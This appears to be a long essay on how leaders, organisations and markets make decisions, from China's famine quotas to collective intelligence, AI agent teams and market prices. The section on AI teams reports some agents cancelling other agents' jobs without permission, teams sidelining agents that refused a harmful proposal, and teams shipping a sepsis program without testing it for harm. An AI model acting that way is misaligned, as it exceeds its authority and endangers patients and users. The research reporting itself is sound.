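Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside, although the countryside as a whole had enough food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories each per day. By a generous estimate, they needed 804 to stay alive. The deaths must therefore have come from unequal distribution. Across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where farms produced more food per person, which was not true in normal years.

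Meng and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the government set each region's grain quota in advance, using harvest data that were often at least two years old. Their example has two farming regions and a city that each need about 100 tons of food. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by 20%. Based on average harvests, the government takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year. In a normal year this leaves them with 144 and 141 tons. In a bad year A grows 200 tons and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. Region A, the more fertile one, goes hungry even though the country has grown 336 tons and needs only about 300.

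Official harvest figures from those years are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, land and population instead. They found the same pattern in 511 counties, using the number of people from each birth year who were still alive in 1990. They roughly estimate that rigid quotas account for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths.

Some of this rigidity came from a poor country's lack of telephones, roads and clerks, but politics made it worse. Purges in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who could have projected the 1959 harvest. Mao Zedong cut meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all decisions about grain, from twice a week to six times a year. He and his followers also refused to believe local reports of low production. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns about a possible famine, but the leadership didn't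 lower the quotas. Peng soon lost his post, while Mao remained party chairman until he died in 1976.

But Mao's disbelief had some basis, because local officials did lie in both directions. Some hid grain to feed their villages or enrich themselves, and others exaggerated harvests to win promotion. A fixed quota removes the reason to lie, since the report no longer affects what the state takes, but it also means that a true report of a failed harvest doesn't lower the quota. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths. The study can't separate the deaths due to Mao's power from those due to bad roads, but even a ruler with excellent judgement would have had trouble running this system on two-year-old data.

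### Overconfident chief executives

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' overconfidence by what the executives did with their own money. Executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Since their salary and reputation already depend on the company, a cautious executive will cash in valuable options early and invest elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they held such options until the year the options expired.

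*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), which covers large American companies from 1980 to 1994, found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. When these executives announced a bid, their company's shares fell by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. The difference in acquisitions was greatest when the company could pay without raising outside money. This fits Deutsch's definition well, because an executive with plenty of cash doesn't have to convince a lender that the deal makes sense.

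Investors can misjudge a merger, so a fall in the share price doesn't prove the merger was a mistake. An executive who held stock options for too long may have been just as overconfident before taking office.

### Does power attract the overconfident?

Selection alone could explain bad judgement at the top. Suppose a company has equal numbers of bold and cautious managers who are equally able. Their results have the same average, but the bold managers take bigger risks, so their results vary twice as much. If the company promotes only managers whose results are at least three of the cautious group's standard deviations above average, a bold manager has a 6.7% chance of promotion and a cautious one has a 0.13% chance. About 98% of those promoted will be bold, even though promotion didn't make anyone bolder. Overconfident people may also impress others. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012)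 found in a series of studies that people who overrated their own abilities gained higher status in groups.

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argued in 2009 that power itself causes a "hubris syndrome", which leaders acquire in office and usually lose after leaving it. Its symptoms include contempt for advice and excessive confidence in their own judgement. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they concluded that George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, among others, had developed it.

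These case reports can't settle the question. Owen and Davidson worked from biographies and public records, knew how each career had ended, and had no comparison group of equally ambitious politicians who never reached the top. Owen had also led a party against Thatcher in the 1987 election. Testing their claim that the symptoms appear in office and fade afterwards would require repeated measurements by people who don't know when each leader held power.

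Malmendier and Tate came closer to a test in *Superstar CEOs* (2009), which found that chief executives did worse after winning prestigious awards from the business press. Some decline is likely anyway, because people tend to win awards after unusually good luck, so the study also compared winners with similar executives who hadn't won. The winners still did worse, especially at companies with weak oversight, and they were paid more. Selection can't easily explain a change in the same person. But an award brings status more than authority, and the winners may have been distracted rather than overconfident, because they also spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards.

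Close elections would be a better test of whether holding office causes overconfidence. Candidates who barely win and those who barely lose should be about equally overconfident beforehand, so if the winners make worse forecasts five years later, office is the likely cause. To learn whether overconfident people are more likely to rise, researchers would need to test people before their careers begin and follow them. The Swedish conscription tests came early enough, but their published scores don't separate overconfidence from other traits.

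Neither test would detect a case where a leader's judgement stays the same but the information they receive gets worse. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the reports a leader receives with an independent measure, such as satellite data on harvests, before and after the leader gains the power to punish the people who write the reports.

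## Organisations: arguments and experiments on control without superior thinking

Leaders act through organisations, and a large organisation controls far more than any of its members could alone. Some writers conclude that corporations are already superintelligences. That would be surprising, because corporations consist of people with ordinary abilities. Either ordinary people can think far better as a group than any of them can alone, or a corporation gets its power from something other than thinking.

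### The case that corporations are already superintelligent

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that people were worrying about the wrong artificial creatures. He saw very little risk of robots taking over the world, but thought corporations already met a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, because they have goals, make plans and use their resources to carry them out. He also considered a large corporation a separate agent from even its most powerful member, and gave the example of Apple, which pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He wrote that companies such as Exxon negotiate with sovereign states as peers, and that only a few states are more powerful than these companies.

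The novelist Charles Stross gave a popular version of the argument in a talk in Leipzig in December 2017. He described corporations as old, slow AIs and compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. The same month, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed News that the AI in such stories behaves a lot like a company trying to increase its market share at any cost. In Chiang's view, both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

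All three make a good case that corporations are powerful and can pursue goals that few of their members would choose, but none shows that a corporation thinks better than a person. Kuipers even says that corporations have no imagination of their own, and that Apple relied on Jobs for it. Calling corporations superintelligent is a further claim about their ability, and it needs separate evidence.

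### Designing an aircraft and playing Go

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, checks the analogy one ability at a time. Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft, had it tried to play Go in 2010, could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion.

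The difference is in how well the work divides. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n people can split the rest, they finish faster than one person by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Suppose 1% of the work of designing an aircraft has to happen in sequence. A thousand engineers will then finish about 91 times as fast as one, who might not finish in a lifetime. But if 80% of the thinking behind a Go move has to happen in sequence, a thousand players will be only 1.25 times as fast as one, and a million will be hardly any faster.

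A bigger company is more likely to employ a brilliant Go player, but the best player's skill rises slowly with the company's size. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 randomly chosen people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. Hiring a hundred times as many people therefore raises the best player's skill by little more than one standard deviation.

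Arbital's other example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the world's best player, and the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team chose each of its moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The World did much better than a similar crowd had in 1996, when Anatoly Karpov beat it easily. Organisation was probably part of the reason. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American champion, kept a shared tree of analysis, which she updated with everyone's suggestions and refutations. The World followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On move 18, the other three official analysts recommended the same knight move. Krush recommended a subtle pawn move that the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had found, and it won the vote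 by 43% to 35%. The World also had help from chess software and several grandmasters, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Krush's coordination. Even with this help, the 50,000 people didn't beat their single opponent, who at times consulted two grandmasters himself.

So a company can be superhuman at work that is easy to divide among people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls extreme cases of this collective superintelligence. But according to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

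### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

Arbital describes the gap between companies and a superintelligence using two kinds of efficiency. A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict whether a given estimate it makes is too high or too low, even if it is often wrong. Suppose a company's last ten projects all ran about 30% over schedule, and it announces that the next one will take a year. You could reasonably expect it to take nearly 16 months, so the company isn't epistemically efficient relative to you.

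A system is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can't find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it uses. Modern chess programs are instrumentally efficient relative to every human player, so if you think you see a better move than the program's, you are almost certainly wrong.

According to Arbital, companies lack both kinds of efficiency, except perhaps for a few that have run well-funded internal prediction markets. The stock market's estimate of a company can be efficient even when the company isn't, and the share price often drops right after the company does something stupid. The takeover bids by overconfident chief executives that Malmendier and Tate studied fit this description, as many investors apparently thought that not bidding would have been better. But Arbital gives no data on how often outsiders have better plans than managers, and people tend to remember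 the times their criticism of a company proved right.

Someone who sees a better strategy for an oil company usually can't make the company follow it. To act on it, they would have to persuade the board, buy a large stake or start a rival. Companies, like rulers, can therefore stay powerful even when many people can see their mistakes.

Arbital lists several advantages that a superintelligence might have over a company. The superintelligence could think much faster, improve its own algorithms and run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, while a company has to hire people who communicate slowly and have their own interests. Companies are also surrounded by governments and rivals of similar ability. A chief executive who had a competitor murdered would personally risk prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders. Arbital concludes that we shouldn't infer from the history of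 companies that superintelligence would be no more dangerous.

This is a good objection to using companies as reassurance. But Arbital's list describes an imagined system, and later experiments on real AI teams cast doubt on the assumption that copies cooperate perfectly.

### Where an organisation's control comes from

Companies still control a great deal despite their mediocre strategy. At least five things give an organisation control without improving anyone's thinking.

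Pooled capital lets people buy what none of them could buy alone. An advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion, which is $1,000 each from 20 million people. Most of those people would never put money into a stranger's factory if they could lose their homes when it failed. Limited liability removes that risk because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. A shareholder who wants to leave sells to another investor, so the money stays in the factory.

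Legal personality means that the law treats an organisation as a single party that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Without it, a supplier to a business with 10,000 owners would have to work out which of them a contract bound, and what happened when one of them died. A company can also own other companies, and Kuipers points out that people can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible.

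Delegated authority lets one decision direct many people. If every manager has eight subordinates, a chief executive with five levels below can direct 37,448 people while speaking to only eight. The authority belongs to the job, so a new chief executive has it from the first day. Long chains of command distort the information passed up them, but an order can be effective even when it is based on bad information.

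Working in parallel helps organisations in conflicts as well as in design. A company can open shops in 50 cities, lobby several governments and fight a dozen lawsuits in the same week. A person who sues it may have a better case and a cleverer lawyer, but still run out of time and money before the company does.

Long life gives wealth time to grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $7 million in 40 years, roughly one career, and about $17 billion in 200 years. Kuipers thinks this gives companies a big advantage over people. However, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about half of publicly traded American companies disappear within ten years, or nearly 7% a year. If companies lost everything when they disappeared, the average company's wealth would shrink despite the 5% growth. But many disappear by merging, and their assets pass to another company.

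The East India Company had all five. It received its charter in 1600, raised money from shareholders in London and came to rule much of India with an army of more than 200,000. But its legal position was created by a state and could be revoked by one, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories.

These advantages are part of an organisation's position. If average people replaced a company's managers overnight, the company would still have its factories and contracts. Reaching that position may have taken skill, and enough bad decisions would eventually lose it. But the organisation's control at any given moment doesn't depend on anyone in it being exceptionally clever.

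### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Some researchers think groups also differ in how well they think, in a way that their members' abilities don't explain. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five to see whether groups that do well at one task tend to do well at others, as individuals do.

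In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, typing, planning a shopping trip and making moral judgements. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28. One factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation, and the next accounted for 18%. A group's c correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played checkers (draughts) against a computer, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18.

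The second study had 152 groups and found a factor that accounted for 44% of the variation. Its final task was an architectural design problem. When 63 people worked on it alone, their intelligence correlated with their performance at 0.33. When groups worked on it, the members' average intelligence correlated with the group's performance at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the cleverest member. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on c.

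The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because the leading factor would account for at least 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated. The factor was also much less general than its name suggests. In the first study it accounted for about 74% of the variation in the groups' puzzle scores, but only 14% in brainstorming and 18% in moral judgement. With only 40 groups, the measured correlation of 0.27 between c and the cleverest member's intelligence is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.5.

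Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence for a general factor. They found that it explained little of the variation on many tasks, and that two statistical artefacts may have inflated it. One was low effort, because a group that doesn't try will do badly on every task, which makes the scores correlate even if no group is more able than another. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

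The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a robust general factor of collective intelligence, and the way groups worked together was about twice as important in predicting it as the members' individual skill. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a later analysis of the same number of people and groups, favours a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

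But Woolley and Malone worked on both the original study and the 2021 analysis. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the correlations they were designed to test. These findings are a good reason to treat the general factor as unproven.

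The disputed studies do agree that a group with clever members isn't necessarily clever as a group. In the five samples where Rowe and colleagues could check, members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06 with performance on later group tasks. In three earlier meta-analyses, which covered a wider range of teams, the correlation averaged 0.28. Even at 0.28, members' average intelligence would account for only about 8% of the variation in group performance.

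### Facts that only one member knows

This link is weak partly because groups often fail to use what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. All three also had neutral points.

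In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members read the same good points. Each member read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the members of these groups still had every fact, so in principle they could have discovered that A was better.

Stasser and Titus predicted that discussion wouldn't correct the bias. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four members then has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. After the discussion, the average member would know 3.8 good and 4 bad points about A, and 4 good and 1.9 bad points about B, so B would still look much better. The real bias may be stronger, because people tend to mention facts that support the candidate they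 already prefer.

The experiment confirmed the prediction. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 83% of groups chose A when everyone had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter did when the facts were split. A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found the same problem. Groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer when important facts were split between members.

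Nobody in these groups feared a boss or had a reason to lie. A dictator who stopped punishing bad news could therefore still not hear the most important fact if only one adviser knew it.

AI systems have the same problem. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave three tasks of this kind to people and to copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one, a group of four had to choose where to send a town's evacuees. All four knew the same seven facts, which made the right destination look bad, and each had one further fact that the group needed. The table gives the share of correct answers across the three tasks.

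| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to get them from other agents. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of agents from 15 models averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Larger groups did worse, and a model's reasoning ability didn't reliably predict how well its groups did. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may share information better. Li and colleagues also found that a simple, structured way to communicate helped substantially.

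### Teams of AI agents

Like companies, AI teams do better when their work can be divided. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 set-ups and found that coordination lowers performance when it doesn't suit the task, for example when the steps have to happen in sequence. When the work divides well, large teams can achieve a great deal. OpenAI used many agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluids.

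Adding agents also has drawbacks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of AI teams building web applications, found that each agent had the least text to process in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination required more processing than the extra agents saved.

AI teams may also pursue different goals from their members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. When some agents refused to work on a harmful consulting proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. But in the two software tasks, a better business score nearly always came with a worse ethics score, so the teams may have had different priorities rather than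 more ability.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, at $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each discharged.

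The researchers gave this task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a task about recommending news without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

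Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Each programmer worked on one part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix any harm they found. A single agent's advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it. This suggests that the explanation is right, but the AI that labelled these behaviours already knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

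This effect is well known in humans. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of students who thought nobody else could hear a person having a seizure went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, there is still an 84% chance that at least one will, so the victim is about as safe with five bystanders as with one. In the AI teams, however, the chance that at least one of the nine agents would test the whole program was lower than the chance that a lone agent would.

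Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably fix the problem, and neither did a group chat. The best solution was to make one agent responsible for safety, with the authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. The World's chess team had similarly relied on Krush and her analysis tree.

The agents in that study all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve, and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models. The figures for the computing budget and the code queue are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

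| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing task, participation fell sharply as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. People also do less in larger groups. In Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments in the 1880s, each man in a team of eight pulled about half as hard as he did alone. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault and cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

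Better information sharing wouldn't have solved the clinic agents' problem. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but no agent used them to book the patient in time. Opus 5's agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they relied on shared patient notes and couldn't message each other directly, compared with 69.5% when they could.

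Clear instructions mostly fixed this. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to put urgent patients off, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator scored 84.3% without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't fairly test whether a team can beat it. But it is much easier to improve how every copy of an AI model behaves than to retrain a hospital's staff.

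Copies also think too much alike, a weakness that human groups mostly don't have. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose where to send its request. Groups running on a Gemini model completed 5.0 jobs on average. When the researchers showed each agent a different number, the average rose to 7.3, because the agents no longer all made the same choice. Showing all nine the same number made no clear difference.

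## Markets: how prices gather information that no trader has

The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment often chose the wrong candidate because they rarely mentioned facts that nobody else knew. In a market, someone with good news about a company can buy its shares without telling anyone why, and other people can learn something from the rise in the price. Economists call this *information aggregation*, the combining of facts held by different people into one price, forecast or decision.

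Admirers of markets make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a price can reflect more information than any trader has. The other is that a market steers production, for example by moving tin to the factories that need it most, without anyone having set that goal. Different experiments test the two claims, and a market can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

### Hayek's argument

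The economist Friedrich Hayek made both claims in his case against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that nobody ever knows every resource and every want, though economists had often treated running an economy as a calculation for someone who does. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is idle. Somebody on the spot knows it, but it is lost when officials add everything up into statistics. The Chinese government set its grain quotas from totals of this kind.

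In Hayek's best-known example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

Suppose four factories each use 25 tonnes of tin a year. A tonne is worth $40,000 to the first, $30,000 to the second, $25,000 to the third and $20,000 to the fourth. A mine closes, and the supply falls from 100 tonnes to 75. The price rises above $20,000, the fourth factory switches to another metal, and the economy loses $500,000 of value. If a planner instead cut every factory's tin by a quarter, the economy would lose about $719,000.

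The planner could do as well as the market if the factories reported honestly what tin was worth to them. But each factory would get more tin by exaggerating, just as Chinese villages could keep more grain by hiding it. In a market, a factory that exaggerates has to pay for the extra tin.

Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system and admitted that their adjustments were probably never perfect. He offered an argument and an example, the market for tin, but no measurements. The example is stronger support for the claim that prices guide what people do than for the claim that prices gather information, because nobody can check the market price of tin against a true price. By contrast, people eventually find out what a share or a bet on an election was worth.

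### Why prices can't contain everything

If a share price already contained everything that research could reveal, anyone could learn it for free from the price, so nobody would pay for research. But then the price would contain none of that information, and research would be worth paying for again. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this paradox.

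In the model, part of a share's future value is something that anyone can discover by paying a cost c. The rest is luck. Traders who don't pay try to work out the discovery from the price, but the number of shares for sale also varies at random. A high price could therefore mean good news or a shortage of shares. Traders go on paying for research until it is only just worth the cost, and at that point:

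variance left after seeing the price = e^(2ac) × variance left after doing the research

The variance measures how uncertain a trader is about the share's value, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *a* × *c* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.22. Suppose research would cut the typical error in valuing a share from $22 to $10. Someone who only looks at the price will then be off by about $11. They get most of the benefit for free, and other people keep paying for research because it removes the remaining $1 of error.

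In this model, the price contains slightly less information than the traders who did the research have, because they all bought the same fact. A price can contain more information than any one trader has only if different traders know different things.

The formula also has no term for the random supply of shares. More randomness makes it easier for informed traders to profit without revealing what they know, so more traders pay for research, until the price is as informative as before. This happens only while some uninformed traders remain who can switch to paying for research. This effect suggests that foolish or dishonest trading may do less lasting damage to prices than one would expect.

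### A laboratory market in which nobody knows the answer

To test whether a price can be more accurate than every trader, experimenters have to control what each trader knows. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, did this by giving traders different clues. Traders bought and sold certificates whose value depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, the experimenters had drawn. If the state was Z, the experimenters told half of the traders "not X" and the other half "not Y". No trader could work out the state alone, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

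In one version, a certificate paid 50 in state X, 240 in Y and 490 in Z, and the three states were equally likely. A trader who hears "not X" should value it at 365, the average of 240 and 490. One who hears "not Y" should value it at 270, and one who hears "not Z" at 145. If traders use only their own clue, those with the highest valuation buy all the certificates and set the price.

| True state | Clues in the room | Price if traders use only their own clue | Price if they also learn from the market |
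|---|---|---|---|
| X | not Y, not Z | 270 | 50 |
| Y | not X, not Z | 365 | 240 |
| Z | not X, not Y | 365 | 490 |

If traders learned nothing from each other, the price would be the same in states Y and Z, although the certificate is worth twice as much in Z. To tell the two states apart, traders have to notice what others are willing to do. A trader who has heard "not X" knows the state is Y or Z. If it is Y, half of the room has heard "not Z" and should be willing to sell at 200. If nobody will sell at 200, those people must have heard "not Y", so the certificate is worth 490.

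Students sometimes reached this answer. Plott and Sunder (1983), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, lists the average price for every period. In the last few periods of one market, certificates worth 50, 240 and 490 sold for average prices of 50, 240 and 489, although no trader had the information that those prices contained.

The experiment had three series, and the outcome depended on what people were trading:

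- In series A there was one kind of certificate, but it paid different amounts to different traders. Prices failed to reveal the state.
- In series B the payments still differed, but there were three kinds of certificate, each of which paid out in only one state. Prices mostly revealed the state.
- In series C there was one kind of certificate and it paid everyone the same. This also worked.

The failure in series A makes sense. If a certificate pays some traders 300 in state Z and others 230 in state X, a bid of 200 could come from someone who thinks the state is Z or from someone who thinks it is X. Nobody can learn much from that bid.

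These successes came from only five markets. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, registered their plan and then repeated all five with 144 students and four times as much data. This time the prices did not reveal the state. One kind of certificate was worth up to 230 in state X and nothing otherwise. The last time X came up, the certificate sold for 215 on average in the original and 98 in the replication. In the next two periods it was worthless, but students in the replication still paid 69 and 78 for it.

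In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) then combined the two features that had seemed to help, a separate certificate for each state and equal payments for everyone. Prices in these markets reliably combined the clues. This is good news for prediction markets, where people bet on events, because they usually have both features. A typical contract pays $1 to whoever holds it if a certain candidate wins. But a market's design matters a lot, and an ordinary share is more like the certificates that failed, because it is one asset that depends on many things at once and its owners have different tax bills and attitudes to risk.

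Some facts are hard for a market to combine even in theory. Suppose two traders each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. The two results together determine what the contract pays, but each trader thinks the chance of a match is 50%, whatever their own coin shows. Both will therefore value the contract at 50 cents, and neither can learn anything from the other's bids. If they could talk, they would find the answer in a few seconds by telling each other what they saw.

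### Traders that bid at random

Traders had to reason carefully about each other in Plott and Sunder's markets, but getting goods to the right people requires much less reasoning. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how Sunder and Dan Gode discovered this while teaching a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University. They published their results in 1993.

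Twelve students traded an imaginary good. Each seller had a private cost for every unit, and each buyer had a private value. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices quickly reached that range. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and the programs' prices reached it too, but more erratically. The students wanted to compete against a program by their teachers, Gode and Sunder, who wrote one with a single line of code. Its sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and its buyers offered a random price between zero and their value.

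These "zero-intelligence" traders achieved about 99% of the largest possible total gain from trade, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

A simple example shows why random bids do so little harm. Suppose a seller has one item that cost nothing to make and is worth $100 to one buyer and $40 to each of a large crowd. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. The crowd's best bid will be almost $40, so the $100 buyer loses only when she bids less than that, which is 40% of the time. Each such loss wastes $60 of value, so the average waste is $24 out of a possible $100.

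Other numbers don't make it much worse. If the item is worth a share b as much to the crowd as to the best buyer, then:

average waste = b × (1 − b)

The loss in efficiency is never more than a quarter. Rivals who value the item highly win more often, but less value is lost when they do. Letting sellers name prices as well raises the guaranteed efficiency from 75% to 81%. Most markets do better still because they don't have an unlimited number of rivals. This trade-off comes from the rule that the highest bid wins, not from a decision by any trader.

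Critics have argued that the programs weren't as stupid as their name suggests. When Gode and Sunder let them bid above their value or sell below their cost, the market worked badly. The 1993 paper treated the ban on losses as a budget limit that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no market does this. A buyer with $100 can pay $80 for something worth $60 to her, so refusing a bad deal is a sensible decision by the trader. They seem to be right, and Sunder now writes that traders need "the judgment to avoid losses", although this is still very little judgement.

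The random traders also did worse on price than on efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat calculated that prices within a typical trading period varied about five times as much as they did with human traders. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that even the average price can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand aren't symmetrical.

Suppose ten sellers each have an item that cost them $50, and three buyers each value one at $200. Competition should push the price down to about $50. But sellers who choose prices at random between $50 and $200 don't notice when a rival is cheaper, so nearly every sale will be above $50. Given enough rounds, all three buyers still get an item. Since every item cost the same to make, the trade is perfectly efficient, but the price is too high. Someone who used that price to decide whether to build another factory would build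 one that isn't needed.

Markets can get goods to the traders who value them most even when prices are misleading. Accurate prices require traders who learn, though they may not have to learn much. Cliff and Bruten gave their trading programs an elementary form of machine learning, which brought prices significantly closer to those of human traders.

### Share prices after the Challenger disaster

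Outside the laboratory, nobody controls who knows what, so it is much harder to tell whether a price was more accurate than every trader. The most famous case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after its launch at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, while the New York Stock Exchange was open. Sutter's *The space shuttle and the stock market* lists the shuttle's four main contractors. Rockwell International made the shuttle and its engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters.

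By the end of the day, Thiokol's shares had fallen by nearly 12%, and those of the other three by about 3%. A presidential commission took months to establish that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, concluded that trading had seemingly singled out the right company almost at once, but they couldn't work out how the information had got into the price.

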